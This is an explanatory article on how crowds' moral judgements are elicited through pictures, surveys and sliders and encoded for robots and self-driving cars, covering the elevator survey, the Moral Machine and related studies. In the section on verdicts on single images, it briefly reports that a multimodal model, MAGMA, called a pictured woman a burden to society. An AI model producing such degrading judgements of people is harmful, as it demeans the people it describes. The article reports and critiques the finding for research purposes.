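# Visual specification of ethics by crowds: how lay people's moral judgements are elicited, encoded and combined for autonomous systems

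## What it means for a crowd to specify a machine's ethics

Visual specification of ethics by crowds is a set of methods for deciding what an autonomous system, such as a delivery robot or a self-driving car, may do. Researchers show many lay people a situation through a picture, an animation, a menu or a physical model, ask what the machine should do, and turn the answers into a form a computer can use. The best-known project is the Moral Machine, a website where millions of visitors judged illustrated crashes involving self-driving cars. Most projects are far smaller, and a pilot with eight respondents can demonstrate every step.

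A *state* is the situation a system is in, and an *action* is something it can do there. An *ethical specification* states, in a form a machine can use, which actions are permitted, forbidden or preferred in which states. "If a person is waiting and the mail is not urgent, let the person go first" is close to a specification, but "Be considerate" is not, because a robot cannot check it against its sensors. *Elicitation* means drawing out and recording people's moral judgements. *Encoding* means translating those judgements into rules, weights, trained models or written principles, and *aggregation* means combining many people's judgements into one specification. Designers can aggregate first and encode the result, or encode each person's views separately and then combine them.

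### The elevator survey

The Open Roboethics initiative's *If a robot can't share the elevator, should it yield?* describes a robot that has mail to deliver and needs an elevator, but someone is already there and the robot cannot share the elevator with a person for safety reasons. The initiative is a think tank that wants users, industry, policymakers and academics to have a say in how engineers design robots. *What should a robot do?* (Robohub, 2014), by the initiative's co-founder AJung Moon, gives the details of the survey on this case.

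The survey varied three things: whether the mail was urgent; whether the person was standing empty-handed, carrying something heavy or using a wheelchair; and whether the person was inside the elevator or still waiting for it. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 states. The robot had the same four actions in each:

- yield, with the words "Go ahead. I will ride the next one";
- stand by the elevator and do nothing;
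- refuse to yield, announce that it has urgent mail, ask the person to exit, and take the elevator;
- open a dialogue, in which it explains its urgent mission and asks whether the person is in a hurry.

A full set of instructions assigns one of the four actions to each of the twelve states, so there are 4¹², or 16,777,216, ways to program this robot. A rule that forbids certain actions in certain states is a *constraint*. Constraints alone rarely determine what a machine does. For example, forbidding one action in every state still leaves 3¹², or 531,441, possible programs.

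Eight people ranked the four behaviours online by how appropriate they were in each of the twelve versions. The researchers combined the rankings to find the behaviours the group considered most and least appropriate in each version, then encoded the results as rewards for a learning algorithm. The algorithm tried out behaviours in the different scenarios, earning the largest positive reward for the group's top choice and the largest negative reward for its bottom choice. Training continued until the algorithm consistently selected the top choice. Finally, the team programmed a PR2, a research robot made by Willow Garage, to detect which of the twelve scenarios was closest to the one in front of it and carry out the group's top choice for that scenario.

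With only twelve states, a table listing the winning behaviour for each would have made the robot act the same way without any learning. Learning becomes useful when there are thousands of states and nobody can fill in every row.

When the mail was urgent, the group's top choice was to open a dialogue and its bottom choice was to do nothing. When the mail was not urgent, the top choice was to yield and the bottom choice was to refuse. Both results held whoever the person was. Of the three things the survey varied, only urgency changed the top choice, so a wheelchair user already inside the elevator got the same treatment as an empty-handed person outside it. Two rules can therefore describe the winning behaviours, and Robohub seems to overstate the result when it concludes that ethical behaviour is highly dependent on context and is more than a set of inflexible rules.

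The dialogue option may explain this. If the robot can ask people whether they are in a hurry, respondents don't have to decide how much a wheelchair or a heavy box should count, since the person can bring it up. But the option also postpones the decision. None of the four behaviours covers what the robot should do if the person says yes, so for urgent mail the crowd specified that the robot should ask, but left someone else to decide the outcome.

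The wording may also be flawed. In Robohub's account, the robot mentions an urgent delivery in both the refusal and the dialogue. If respondents read those lines unchanged in the versions with ordinary mail, they were judging a robot that lies, and some may have supported yielding because they disliked the lie.

Robohub rightly calls the survey a pilot, since it had only eight respondents. Suppose five of the eight had put dialogue first in some version. Even with a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of the whole population that agrees would run from about 31% to 86%. Had all eight agreed, the true share could still plausibly be as low as 63%. The initiative claims on its own page that the exercise put "the moral and social norms of the stakeholders" into the design process, which overstates what eight people's answers can show. The pilot did establish that answers to a questionnaire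 can determine what a physical robot does in a corridor.

### Why ask lay people

The older way of giving a machine ethics is to start from a theory. Researchers have tried to derive rules for robots from utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. These rules tend to be too vague to execute or require too much computation, and they sometimes contradict each other. Someone also still has to choose the theory.

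Experts can instead write examples by hand, but there are few experts and many situations. *Towards ethical multimodal systems* (2023), a project to build a dataset of images with ethical questions and answers, started from an earlier set of 100 handcrafted examples. Those examples had taken a lot of labour and reflected their makers' personal biases, so the project turned to a crowd, using a bot on the chat platform Discord. It avoided the paid marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk for fear that payment would influence the ethical judgements. The team compiled 218 images. About two-thirds of the prompts received only one evaluation, which brings back the individual bias the crowd was meant to dilute.

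Another reason concerns whose values end up in the machine. *Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics* (Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos, 2011) observed that robots had been deployed in areas like war and eldercare according to government, military and healthcare policy, without specific input from professional or lay opinion. *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention* (Mital, Gnisa and colleagues, 2026) still describes a growing gap between the design of autonomous behaviour and the values of the public. An engineer's training doesn't settle what a robot should do, even in grave cases, such as whether a care robot should hand a sick woman at home a bottle she wants but can't quite reach. In the opening of Motherboard's *Will Robots Be Able to Help Us Die?*, which describes this case, the robot assesses her needs and ignores her wants.

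Experts and lay people may also reach their answers differently. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022) surveyed both groups on two scenarios, an older adult sorting pills and a child playing a game. The lay adults gave their own ethical choices, while the experts applied formal ethical frameworks. A designer who wants to know what a household will accept needs the lay answers, though the experts' answers are probably more useful for a reasoned defence of the robot's conduct. These are all reasons to consult the public, but it is harder to say whether its judgement should be binding, since majorities can be ignorant or cruel.

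Projects differ in whether they start with principles or judgements. In Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition*, a team designed an ethical solution for a home delivery robot before the public saw it. One of its rules was that the robot would hand the mother's work materials only to her, to respect her privacy. Readers could then give their view of the finished solution in a poll. The elevator survey started with rankings of particular cases, and a policy was computed from them. Cal State Fullerton's *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Social Robots* also starts with judgements, gathering opinions on dilemmas as data for machine learning.

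Starting with principles and starting with cases each have a typical weakness. The privacy rule covers packages that nobody has thought of yet, but it may give the wrong answer when, for example, the mother is ill and has sent her son to the door. Case-by-case judgements, meaning verdicts on one action in one situation, give clear guidance on the cases people saw, but everything else has to be inferred. Starting with principles doesn't have to mean relying on experts, because crowds can write rules too if the interface lets them do so without programming.

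### An ImageNet for ethics

The most ambitious plan to collect judgements first came from EthicsNet, a non-profit that aimed to do for moral behaviour what ImageNet had done for machine vision. ImageNet is a large collection of images sorted into named categories, which researchers used to train and compare their programs. When it launched a public competition called the Guardians' Challenge, EthicsNet (2018) said that machines needed a "storybook" to learn kindness from. The competition offered up to $10,000 in prizes for ideas on how to build one.

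The founder, Nell Watson, wanted to collect basic ethical intuitions in a "fast and simple" way because she thought a simpler task would let more people take part. In *How would you teach AI to be kind?*, she set the modest target of behaviour comparable to "a well-raised young human child or friendly dog". The judges' scorecard gave 30 of its 100 points to viability, including costs that a small non-profit could manage, and 10 to whether a proposal considered the needs of multiple cultures.

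One entry, *Crowd Ethics*, took the ImageNet comparison literally. It argued that no single person or small group could cover the range of everyday situations or be free of bias, and proposed this procedure:

1. Search stock-photo websites for terms such as "everyday life" and "people".
2. Show each picture to many people, who describe it in one sentence and mark the situation as ethical or not.
3. Skip pictures with no moral content, such as a row of empty shopping trolleys.
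4. Keep the pictures on which the crowd generally agrees, and train machines on them.

It came with ten sample labels, five ethical and five not. The ethical examples included a man washing dirty hands, a child brushing her teeth and someone helping a disabled woman to dress. Those labelled not ethical included a man stealing a wallet from a purse and a child doodling on a bathroom wall.

The samples illustrate the problem. Brushing one's teeth is sensible, but it is odd to call it ethical. The word "steals" already contains a moral judgement, which the viewer has to supply because the photograph shows only a hand and a wallet. Helping a woman to dress is kind if she wants the help, and a still picture can't show whether she does. The labels also apply only to what people in photographs are doing, so they don't cover whether a robot that comes across the doodling child should stop him, tell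 his parents or leave him alone. The agreement filter removes the disputed cases, where a designer most needs guidance. Later projects have filtered in a similar way. For *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset of written ethical examples, crowdworkers wrote and labelled each example, and three or four others checked it by majority vote. The dataset excludes examples that split the checkers.

G Gordon Worley won first prize with an entry that opposed building an ImageNet-style dataset. He argued that ethics is harder to label than images because people learn it by acting among others and being corrected. They first learn how to settle particular questions and only later generalise. Useful corrections also depend on the learner. "Never hit another child" works for a small child, but an adult knows about exceptions such as self-defence. Worley saw no reason to think machines would learn differently,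 so he concluded that labelled examples would not be enough. He suggested collecting feedback while a digital assistant does ordinary work for someone, so that people give moral corrections during tasks they already care about.

Most of this argument depends on extending a claim about children to machines, a step Worley offered as an assumption. The assumption is doubtful, since programs learn many things in ways no child does. He is more convincing in his narrower complaint that a photograph shows a scene from outside, whereas a machine must choose what to do from inside it, with the options it has. He also listed drawbacks of his alternative: feedback comes in at human speed, the scheme depends on partnerships with the companies that run the assistants, and people from different cultures will correct the same behaviour in opposite directions.

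Crowds can label the moral content of images in bulk. *MoralCLIP* (2025) draws on SMID, a set of 2,941 images that 2,716 people rated 820,525 times, about 279 ratings per image. The images are annotated on the five dimensions of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into domains such as care and authority. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) tests AI models on Moralise, a set of 2,528 images of real-world scenes, each labelled "morally wrong" or "not morally wrong". Something like the *Crowd Ethics* dataset therefore now exists, but it remains unclear whose values the labels record, a question LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) put to anyone who scores machines on ethics in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*.

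When ImageNet's categories described people, the labels became judgements about them. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) recounts an analysis by a group that included members of the ImageNet team, which found 1,593 of the 2,832 categories describing people potentially offensive.

EthicsNet released a browser extension for annotating websites, photos and videos, but it never became a moral ImageNet. Hack4Impact UIUC, a student group that later worked on the software, reported that the purpose and process of annotating were unclear and that users had no motivation to finish. EthicsNet's Chrome Web Store page lists four users and a last update in April 2022. This is evidence about uptake more than about the idea, which nobody tested at scale.

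The students also built a questionnaire that turns one person's answers into a "token", a portable record, for AI systems to read, of that person's positions on axes such as utilitarianism versus deontology. Watson's later work also focuses on individuals. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (2025) describes a framework for aligning AI agents with individual users' values. Watson led the team behind it, according to Singularity University's *A New Moral Compass for AI*. Personal settings remove the need to reconcile a crowd's views, but they are little help at the elevator, where the robot's owner and the person waiting may have chosen different settings.

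### What counts as a visual interface

Photographs are only one option. A visual interface is any display or object that lets people take in a case, or build an answer, by looking and handling and without writing code. The elevator question could take at least five such forms:

- a picture of the robot, the open doors and a woman in a wheelchair;
- an animation in which the robot rolls up and speaks;
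- a sentence built from menus, such as "if the mail is [not urgent] and a person is [waiting], the robot must [yield]";
- a floor map on which people shade the places where the robot may not stop;
- a cardboard model of the lobby with figures to move around.

The picture and the animation mainly present the case, while the menus and the map mainly capture the answer. The model can do both. An interface may present a case well but capture answers badly, as Mital and colleagues found with a public exhibit in Karlsruhe. They put up four posters with AI-generated images of robots in dilemmas. In one, a child runs into the road and the robot can stop the child or inform the parents. Visitors were asked to pick one of two colour-coded options and write its possible consequences on a Post-it note of the same colour. They left 65 notes, many of them thoughtful, and a designer could learn a lot from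 them. Many supported stepping in when the child was in danger, but there was more hesitation about breaking up a playground fight. However, visitors followed the colour code so inconsistently that the researchers could not reliably count the choices, so a program could do very little with the notes.

### Judgement, preference and prediction

In any interface, the wording of the question determines whether people give a moral judgement, a preference or a prediction. A *moral judgement* is a claim about what the robot may or ought to do, regardless of who is involved. A *preference* is what the respondent would like to happen, and a *prediction* is a guess at what other people would answer. A hypothetical respondent who is late for a meeting when the robot arrives with urgent mail might think the robot ought to go first, want it to wait, and expect most people to favour a dialogue. A robot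 programmed with her answer would therefore behave differently depending on which of the three she was asked for.

Projects in this field blur the distinction between norms and preferences. The elevator survey asked what was appropriate, and Robohub describes the results both as norms and as people's preferences. EthicsNet says of its browser extension that being prosocial "requires learning the preferences of others". That is partly true, since a considerate guest learns what the host likes, but many people would also like a robot that lets them jump the queue, even though it would be unfair to others.

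Incentives can lead people to predict others' judgements instead of giving their own. *Crowd Ethics* suggested points, badges and leaderboards to keep people labelling, in a system that kept only the pictures with general agreement. If points depended on matching the majority, people would score best by guessing what most others would say. It would help to ask separately whether it is acceptable for the robot to ask the person to leave, whether the respondent would want that if they were the person, and what share of people would call it acceptable. The eight people in the elevator survey ranked behaviours on a single scale, so their rankings may mix moral judgement, personal preference and prediction in proportions that nobody can now recover.

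## Judging pictured cases

A *pictured judgement* is a person's moral answer to a case shown in pictures instead of text. In a pictured choice, the respondent sees drawings of two outcomes and picks one. In a pictured verdict, the respondent sees a single image and says whether an action is acceptable.

Choices and verdicts give a designer different information. Suppose people see one drawing of the delivery robot giving up the elevator and another of it asking the person to leave, and most pick the first. They have ranked yielding above asking, but they might still find asking acceptable. A verdict on asking would show whether they do, though it wouldn't show which of two acceptable actions they prefer. A designer therefore needs verdicts to set constraints and choices to rank actions. The number of choices also grows faster as behaviours are added. The robot's four behaviours form six pairs,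 so covering all twelve states takes 72 choices or 48 verdicts. With ten behaviours, it would take 540 choices or 120 verdicts.

### A session on the Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the choices visitors made in the Moral Machine's main mode, called Judge. In this mode, the brakes of a self-driving car have failed. One drawing shows what happens if the car stays on course and the other shows what happens if it swerves, with skulls marking the characters who die. Visitors answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on a drawing. A button opens an optional written description.

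There are 20 characters, including children, elderly people, doctors, athletes, executives, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session has 13 dilemmas, which the software builds as follows:

1. It creates two dilemmas for each of six attributes: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. One further dilemma is entirely random.
2. It matches the two groups so that they differ mainly in the attribute under study. In a gender dilemma, a female doctor faces a male doctor. In a dilemma about numbers, both groups start out the same and one gets extra members.
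3. It randomly varies three more attributes: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally, illegally or without any signal.
4. It shuffles the order of the dilemmas and randomly decides which outcome appears on the left.

There are about 26 million possible cases, not counting the entirely random dilemmas. Even a very popular website can't collect judgements on all of them. Visitors made about 6.1 million decisions in dilemmas about numbers, but there are 21 million such dilemmas, so nobody judged most of them.

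After the 13th dilemma, visitors see a summary they can share on social media. It shows which character they spared most, which they sacrificed most, and how much weight they gave each of the nine attributes compared with other users. One session is weak evidence of an individual's preferences, because someone who ignored gender and in effect tossed a coin would still save the women in both gender dilemmas a quarter of the time. Seeing the summary could also change how people play the next round. The researchers checked this by analysing only first sessions, before anyone had seen a summary, and the nine effects kept their direction and order.

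The site also has a Design mode, in which visitors build their own scenarios, and a Browse mode, in which they look through other people's. Designers can mark a character as injured or use a question mark to show that the character's fate is unknown, whereas in Judge mode everyone who is hit dies. Awad and colleagues left the data from the Design and Browse modes out of their main article. The published results are based on millions of people's choices between outcomes in cases produced by the researchers' own generator.

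### The conjoint estimate

The Moral Machine uses a *conjoint design*, an experiment that randomly varies several attributes at once, to estimate how much each one affects choices. The estimate for age is the chance that visitors spare a young group minus the chance that they spare an old one, averaged over all the other attributes. Statisticians call this the average marginal component effect.

As a smaller example, suppose respondents choose between a drawing in which the person takes the elevator and one in which the robot does. The researchers randomly vary whether the mail is urgent and whether the person uses a wheelchair. The table gives illustrative shares of respondents who let the person go first.

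| | Empty-handed person | Wheelchair user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mail | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Urgent mail | 30% | 70% | 40 points |

The conjoint estimate for the wheelchair is 25 points, the average of the two differences. The wheelchair hardly matters when the mail is ordinary and matters a great deal when it is urgent, so a robot programmed with the average would get both cases wrong. Researchers can estimate such interactions separately, but the headline figures do not include them.

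The average also depends on which pictures people see. If three-quarters of the drawings had shown ordinary mail, simply comparing all wheelchair users with all empty-handed people would give a difference of 17.5 points. The Moral Machine had this problem because it showed dilemmas without crossing signals more often than the others. Its team corrected for this by weighting the answers.

Even after weighting, effect sizes depend on how the researchers paired the characters. In the published results the effect of age is 0.49. Since every younger group faced an older one, visitors saved the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. If half of the age dilemmas had instead put young people against young people, or old against old, visitors would have had to sacrifice one of two similar groups in those cases. Young and old would each have survived half the time there,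 and the overall effect of age would have fallen to about 0.245 without anyone changing their mind. Awad and colleagues did add a few such dilemmas late in the project. They expected that giving them equal weight would halve five of the nine effects and increase three others, so they left them out of the main results to keep the interpretation consistent. A large gap between two attributes in the published ranking therefore partly reflects the choice of pairings.

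Mild agreement and sharp conflict can also produce the same average. An effect of 0.5 could mean that everyone saves the young three times out of four, or that three-quarters of people always save the young and the rest always save the old. A compromise might satisfy the first population, but a quarter of the second would object every time.

### What millions of visitors chose

The published analysis covers 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, collected between June 2016 and December 2017. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured women, fit people, people of higher status and pedestrians who crossed legally. They slightly preferred letting the car stay on course, by about 53% to 47% (an effect of 0.06).

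In a separate analysis, Awad and colleagues compared each character with an ordinary adult. Visitors spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most. The criminal ranked between the dog and the cat. Visitors could identify the criminal from the drawings, but no sensor can detect that a pedestrian is a criminal, so it's hard to see how an engineer could use that last result.

The researchers then looked at the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They calculated the nine effects for each country, put them on a common scale, and grouped the countries whose results were most alike. Three clusters emerged:

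- a Western cluster, with North America and many European countries;
- an Eastern cluster, with Japan and Taiwan as well as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia;
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories once under French rule.

The preferences for young people and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries gave humans less priority over pets than the other clusters did, and favoured women and fit people more strongly. All three clusters gave similar weight to saving pedestrians over passengers and to saving people who cross legally.

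These differences are mostly in the strength of the preferences. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) note in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that most countries agree on the direction, so the three clusters don't represent opposed moralities. Some countries also have little data. If 101 people each complete one session, they answer about 202 age dilemmas, so an effect of 0.49 has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, even if every answer is treated as independent. The clustering therefore gives the United States and a country with so few respondents equal weight, although their estimates differ greatly in reliability.

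Still, the pattern doesn't look like noise. The clusters roughly follow an existing map of cultural values, and they reappeared when the team used only the answers of people who hadn't opened the written descriptions. The further a country's culture is from that of the United States, the more its visitors' answers tended to differ from Americans' (a correlation of 0.49). Visitors from countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare jaywalkers, and those from more economically unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. The team doesn't claim to know what causes these correlations.

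The sample is a bigger concern than the statistics. Most of the users who described themselves were men, had been to college, and were in their twenties or thirties. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the population's gender, age, income and education, almost all the effects kept their direction and order. This is reassuring about those four characteristics, but weighting can't correct for whatever leads people to visit a website about deadly crashes. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers shouldn't treat the data as decisive.

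"The Moral Machine experiment" argues that policymakers should know about the public's moral preferences. It compares the choices of visitors to its website with the guidelines that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017. The commission put human life above animal life, as the visitors did, but it also wanted to prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age. Visitors, however, strongly preferred to save children. Unless they had a fair chance to support the German rule, this doesn't show that the public rejects it.

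### When people can ask for equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. They recruited American and British samples chosen to resemble the two populations and randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, 2,352 remained. In the forced condition, participants said whether cars should save, for example, men or women. In the other condition, they could also answer that cars should treat both groups equally. Unlike the Moral Machine, the survey asked about general policy, one feature at a time.

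In the forced condition, 87.7% chose to save women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it. Because assignment was random, both figures estimate the views of roughly the same population. At least about 86% of people would therefore be expected to save women when forced to choose but prefer equal treatment when it is available.

A respondent can consistently believe that a car should not consider gender and still lean one way when forced to choose. In a specification, the belief would be a constraint on what information the car may use, and the leaning would be a tie-breaker that the constraint makes unnecessary. The forced choice records only the leaning. If respondents had to choose between drawings of the robot making way for a woman or for a man at the elevator, most might pick the woman, even if they wanted the robot to make way for whoever arrived first.

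Bigman and Gray ran two more studies. People might have chosen "treat equally" because, unlike the other answers, it didn't mention killing, so the first of these studies asked 843 Americans about a car that decides who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. In the last study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people would die, and the other also considered age, gender and status. Most people (89.9%) chose the first car. That result is less informative than it looks because the second car combined all three personal features, so neither car suited someone who wanted to favour children but not the rich.

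The Moral Machine team published a reply alongside Bigman and Gray's article. They argued that visitors who thought cars should ignore age could have done so themselves when they chose, and that if millions had, the effect of age would have been close to zero. They also argued that wording matters a lot. One could equally describe equal treatment as a car that "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and when Bigman and Gray used their more neutral wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

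The third point rests on data the team hadn't published before. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors who agreed to help the researchers saw nine sliders, one for each attribute, and could put a slider in the middle to value both sides equally. Among 585,531 users, the middle was the most common position for gender, fitness, staying on course and protecting pedestrians. It was not the most common for species, number of lives, age or obeying the law, where most users leaned the same way as in their choices. Users had favoured high-status characters in the drawings, but on the social status slider they preferred equality.

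The argument about blind visitors is weaker than it seems, because it shows only that people weren't indifferent between young and old when forced to choose, which Bigman and Gray never denied. The sliders are better evidence, but each one started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, so people who had just favoured the young in forced choices began with a slider already set to favour the young. The team found similar results when it also analysed only the sliders that users had moved, but people who move a slider often don't move it far enough to escape the influence of its starting position.

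On gender, fitness and social status, both methods suggest that people want equal treatment when they are given that option, so the published preferences for women, athletes and executives are a poor guide to how a car should behave. The results conflict on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider users leaned towards the young. The samples, wording and starting positions all differed, so it is impossible to tell which difference caused the gap.

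The dispute also shows how much power designers have in choosing the attributes. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. The site's designers left out race and included social status, and visitors couldn't object to either decision.

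### Risk in place of victims

Cars very rarely have to choose between two certain deaths. The Moral Machine assumes that the car can identify everyone and predict exactly what will happen to them, and that it has only two options. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* explains that the team left out the option of slowing down and stopping safely because they wanted participants to face a hard choice. This is reasonable in an experiment on moral psychology but awkward for someone writing a specification, since slowing down is usually what the car should do.

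Cars distribute small risks all the time. When a car passes between a truck and a cyclist, moving a few centimetres away from one brings it closer to the other. No single choice of position is certain to kill anyone, but over billions of such choices the program determines who is more likely to die. Awad and colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem. In their example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists, program A would kill 15 passengers and five cyclists, and program B would kill one passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs reduce total deaths from 100 to 20, but program B prevents almost none of the cyclists' deaths.

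The Moral Machine's answers are not enough to choose between A and B. Respondents' preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak and came from cases in which one group was certain to die. Awad and colleagues say that their data are a useful starting point for studying the statistical problem but don't solve it. They add in a footnote that the responses alone are not sufficient to inform the programming of cars. They defend simple scenarios on the grounds that realistic crashes involve so many factors that it would be hard to draw general conclusions from them.

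Researchers can, however, depict risk in a picture. In a representative survey in Germany, 1,807 people each saw a drawing of a self-driving car between two other road users and could slide the car left or right in 99 steps. The researchers told them that a collision was very unlikely, that moving the car closer to one road user made a collision with that road user more likely, and that any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position made a collision least likely overall.

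On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people and towards the one with fewer. If they had cared only about avoiding collisions, they would have left it in the middle. Moving the car can reduce deaths even if it increases crashes. Suppose, for illustration, that the self-driving car is empty, the vehicle on its left holds five people, the vehicle on its right holds one, and a crash kills everyone in the vehicle that is hit. In the middle, the chance of a collision is one in a million on each side, so a million trips lead to two crashes and six deaths on average. Moving right might halve the risk on the left and double it on the right, which would lead to 2.5 crashes but only 4.5 deaths.

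Participants placed the car in much the same way when they had to imagine sitting in it, even though moving it away from the middle increased their own risk. They probably understood this, since 99 of 108 participants in a follow-up correctly said that the middle was the safest place for the car. People may be more willing to accept a tiny risk for others than to sacrifice their lives, particularly in hypothetical situations.

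A slider has a practical advantage for designers over a choice between two drawings because it records an amount. A motion planner can use the average position directly, whereas an instruction like "keep further from the fuller car" is vague. The survey still simplified the problem. Every collision was fatal, so it couldn't show how people weigh a likely scratch against an unlikely death. Participants also knew how many people were in each vehicle, information a real car often won't have.

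### Verdicts on single images

Asking for a verdict avoids forcing people to choose between two bad outcomes, but the researchers must state clearly what is being judged. In *Towards ethical multimodal systems*, the dataset built with a Discord bot, volunteers judged an AI model's answers to questions about photographs rather than the photographs themselves. The researchers put 14 general questions about their images to the model, MAGMA. One question was whether to help a woman in the picture, and MAGMA's answer was that she was a burden to society. Volunteers rated the answers with a thumbs up for "ethical", a thumbs down for "unethical" or a shrug for "unclear".

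Fifty students judged 1,108 of the model's 2,844 usable answers. About a third came out as unclear. The researchers temporarily set aside the unclear and unjudged answers and gave the remaining 789 to new volunteers. The most common vote determined each answer's label. After 65 volunteers had voted, 369 answers counted as ethical, 386 as unethical and 34 as unclear.

"Most common vote" overstates how much the votes were combined, because a majority could overrule a dissenting vote for only 189 of the 789 answers (24%). Of the rest, 322 had one vote and 278 had two, which could only agree or tie.

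Every full batch also contained ten fixed items that all volunteers judged, and these better show how much people agreed. When fewer than 10% of voters found an item unclear, more than 60% gave it the same ethical label. When more than 25% found it unclear, the rest tended to split almost evenly. Many "unclear" votes are therefore a useful warning that a case is contested. But even 60% is modest agreement, because a randomly chosen voter would give a different label 40% of the time.

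The researchers also used the fixed items to check whether they could trust the volunteers. Excluding people who click at random or deliberately reverse their answers makes sense, but the team also wanted its users to have "a generally approved ethical vision", which is circular in a project that asks the crowd what is ethical. The researchers could mistake a volunteer with an unusual but sincere view for one who was deliberately giving false answers.

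The team then tested whether software could predict the labels. A language model given only the question and the answer matched the volunteers' verdict 52% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that the image was necessary. But a small neural network that also received the image reached only 55% on its test set, and a program that called everything unethical would score 49% on the full dataset. These results therefore don't show that the image is necessary, though it may well be.

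AI models have become much better at interpreting pictures since then, but that won't help much with labels like these. When each label is one person's vote and 40% of people disagree with the majority, even a program that always gave the majority's answer would be marked wrong 40% of the time.

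## How the picture changes the judgement

A picture used to elicit people's moral judgements can also change those judgements. If people let the robot take the elevator after reading a sentence about the case, but not after seeing a drawing of it, then part of the result comes from the drawing.

A picture can change a judgement through information, emotion or viewpoint. A drawing has to show whether the person at the elevator is standing or sitting, which a sentence can leave open. A visible frown or a smashed windscreen makes harm more vivid. The same crash looks different from above, from inside the car and from the road in front of it. A designer can supply missing information and choose the viewpoint, but it is harder to say whether stronger emotion makes people's answers better or worse.

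### Drawings and animations of the same streets

*Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) compared black-and-white line drawings of traffic scenes with colour 3D animations, both accompanied by a written description. The scenes covered eleven themes, such as age, disability and damage to the car. Each theme had a critical version, where harm was likely, and a non-critical one. In one critical scene, an empty car with failed brakes approaches two pedestrians, one of them a small child. In one non-critical scene, the car drives down a narrow street between two pedestrians, one of whom uses a wheelchair.

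Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how relevant ten considerations were, including physical harm, vulnerability, the pedestrian's own responsibility, legality, delay and damage to the car. They didn't choose what the car should do. The researchers expected the animations to make answers more utilitarian, meaning more focused on reducing total harm, because realistic scenes engage people's emotions.

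The biggest change was in the relevance of damage to the car, which averaged 3.8 with drawings and 3.1 with animations in non-critical scenes. The relevance of physical harm rose from 3.58 to 3.77 in those scenes, and the relevance of the pedestrian's responsibility rose from 3.12 to 3.55 in critical ones. Ratings for vulnerability and social status also rose.

Only some of these results fit Gros and colleagues' conclusion that animations lead to more utilitarian answers. Caring more about injuries and less about damage to the car is utilitarian. But someone who only wants to minimise harm has no direct reason to care whose fault the danger was, and animations increased the weight people gave to fault more than the weight they gave to physical harm. In critical scenes, the people who saw animations even rated damage to the car slightly higher than the others did (2.34 against 2.01), though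 the researchers don't list that difference as significant.

The comparison is also weaker than a randomised experiment because the researchers showed the drawings to 103 people, mostly students, and the animations to 101 others about a year later. The second group had twice as many people with master's degrees. Each participant rated physical harm in every scene, and the reported test statistic is only possible if the analysis treated all those ratings as independent. This makes the difference of 0.19 points look more certain than it is. Even if the effect is real, the animations differed from the drawings in colour, movement, depth, detail and camera angle, so nobody can tell which difference caused the effect.

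The most useful result for designers may be how people understood the scenes. Both formats conveyed danger well, with critical scenes recognised as critical in 83% of answers about the drawings and 81% of those about the animations. But non-critical scenes were recognised as non-critical in only 50% of answers about the animations, compared with 60% for the drawings. This suggests another explanation for the main result. People who think someone is about to get hurt will worry less about scratched paint, so the animations may have changed how dangerous participants thought the scenes were without changing their values.

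The animations also made participants more likely to say the researchers' list of considerations was complete (about 64%, against 50% with drawings). Gros and colleagues take this as a sign of better understanding. But only eight people in each group proposed a relevant addition, such as damage to the surroundings, so the animations didn't clearly help reveal what the researchers had overlooked.

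### Pictures in the mind

Readers also form their own pictures. The psychologist Joshua Greene described in WGBH's *Why Mental Pictures Can Sway Your Moral Judgment* (2012) what happens when people hear about an event: "you picture that event in your mind, and then you respond emotionally". He and Elinor Amit tested this idea in *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means*, also available in Spanish as *Como ves, los fines no justifican los medios* (Amit and Greene, 2015).

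They used dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save five people from a runaway train is to push a man into its path. Psychologists call it a characteristically *deontological* judgement to reject the push, because it treats some acts as wrong even if they would lead to less harm overall. Amit and Greene ran three experiments:

- About 50 people matched coloured shapes and then matched written descriptions of shapes. Those who did relatively better with the pictures disapproved more of sacrificing one person (a correlation of 0.37).
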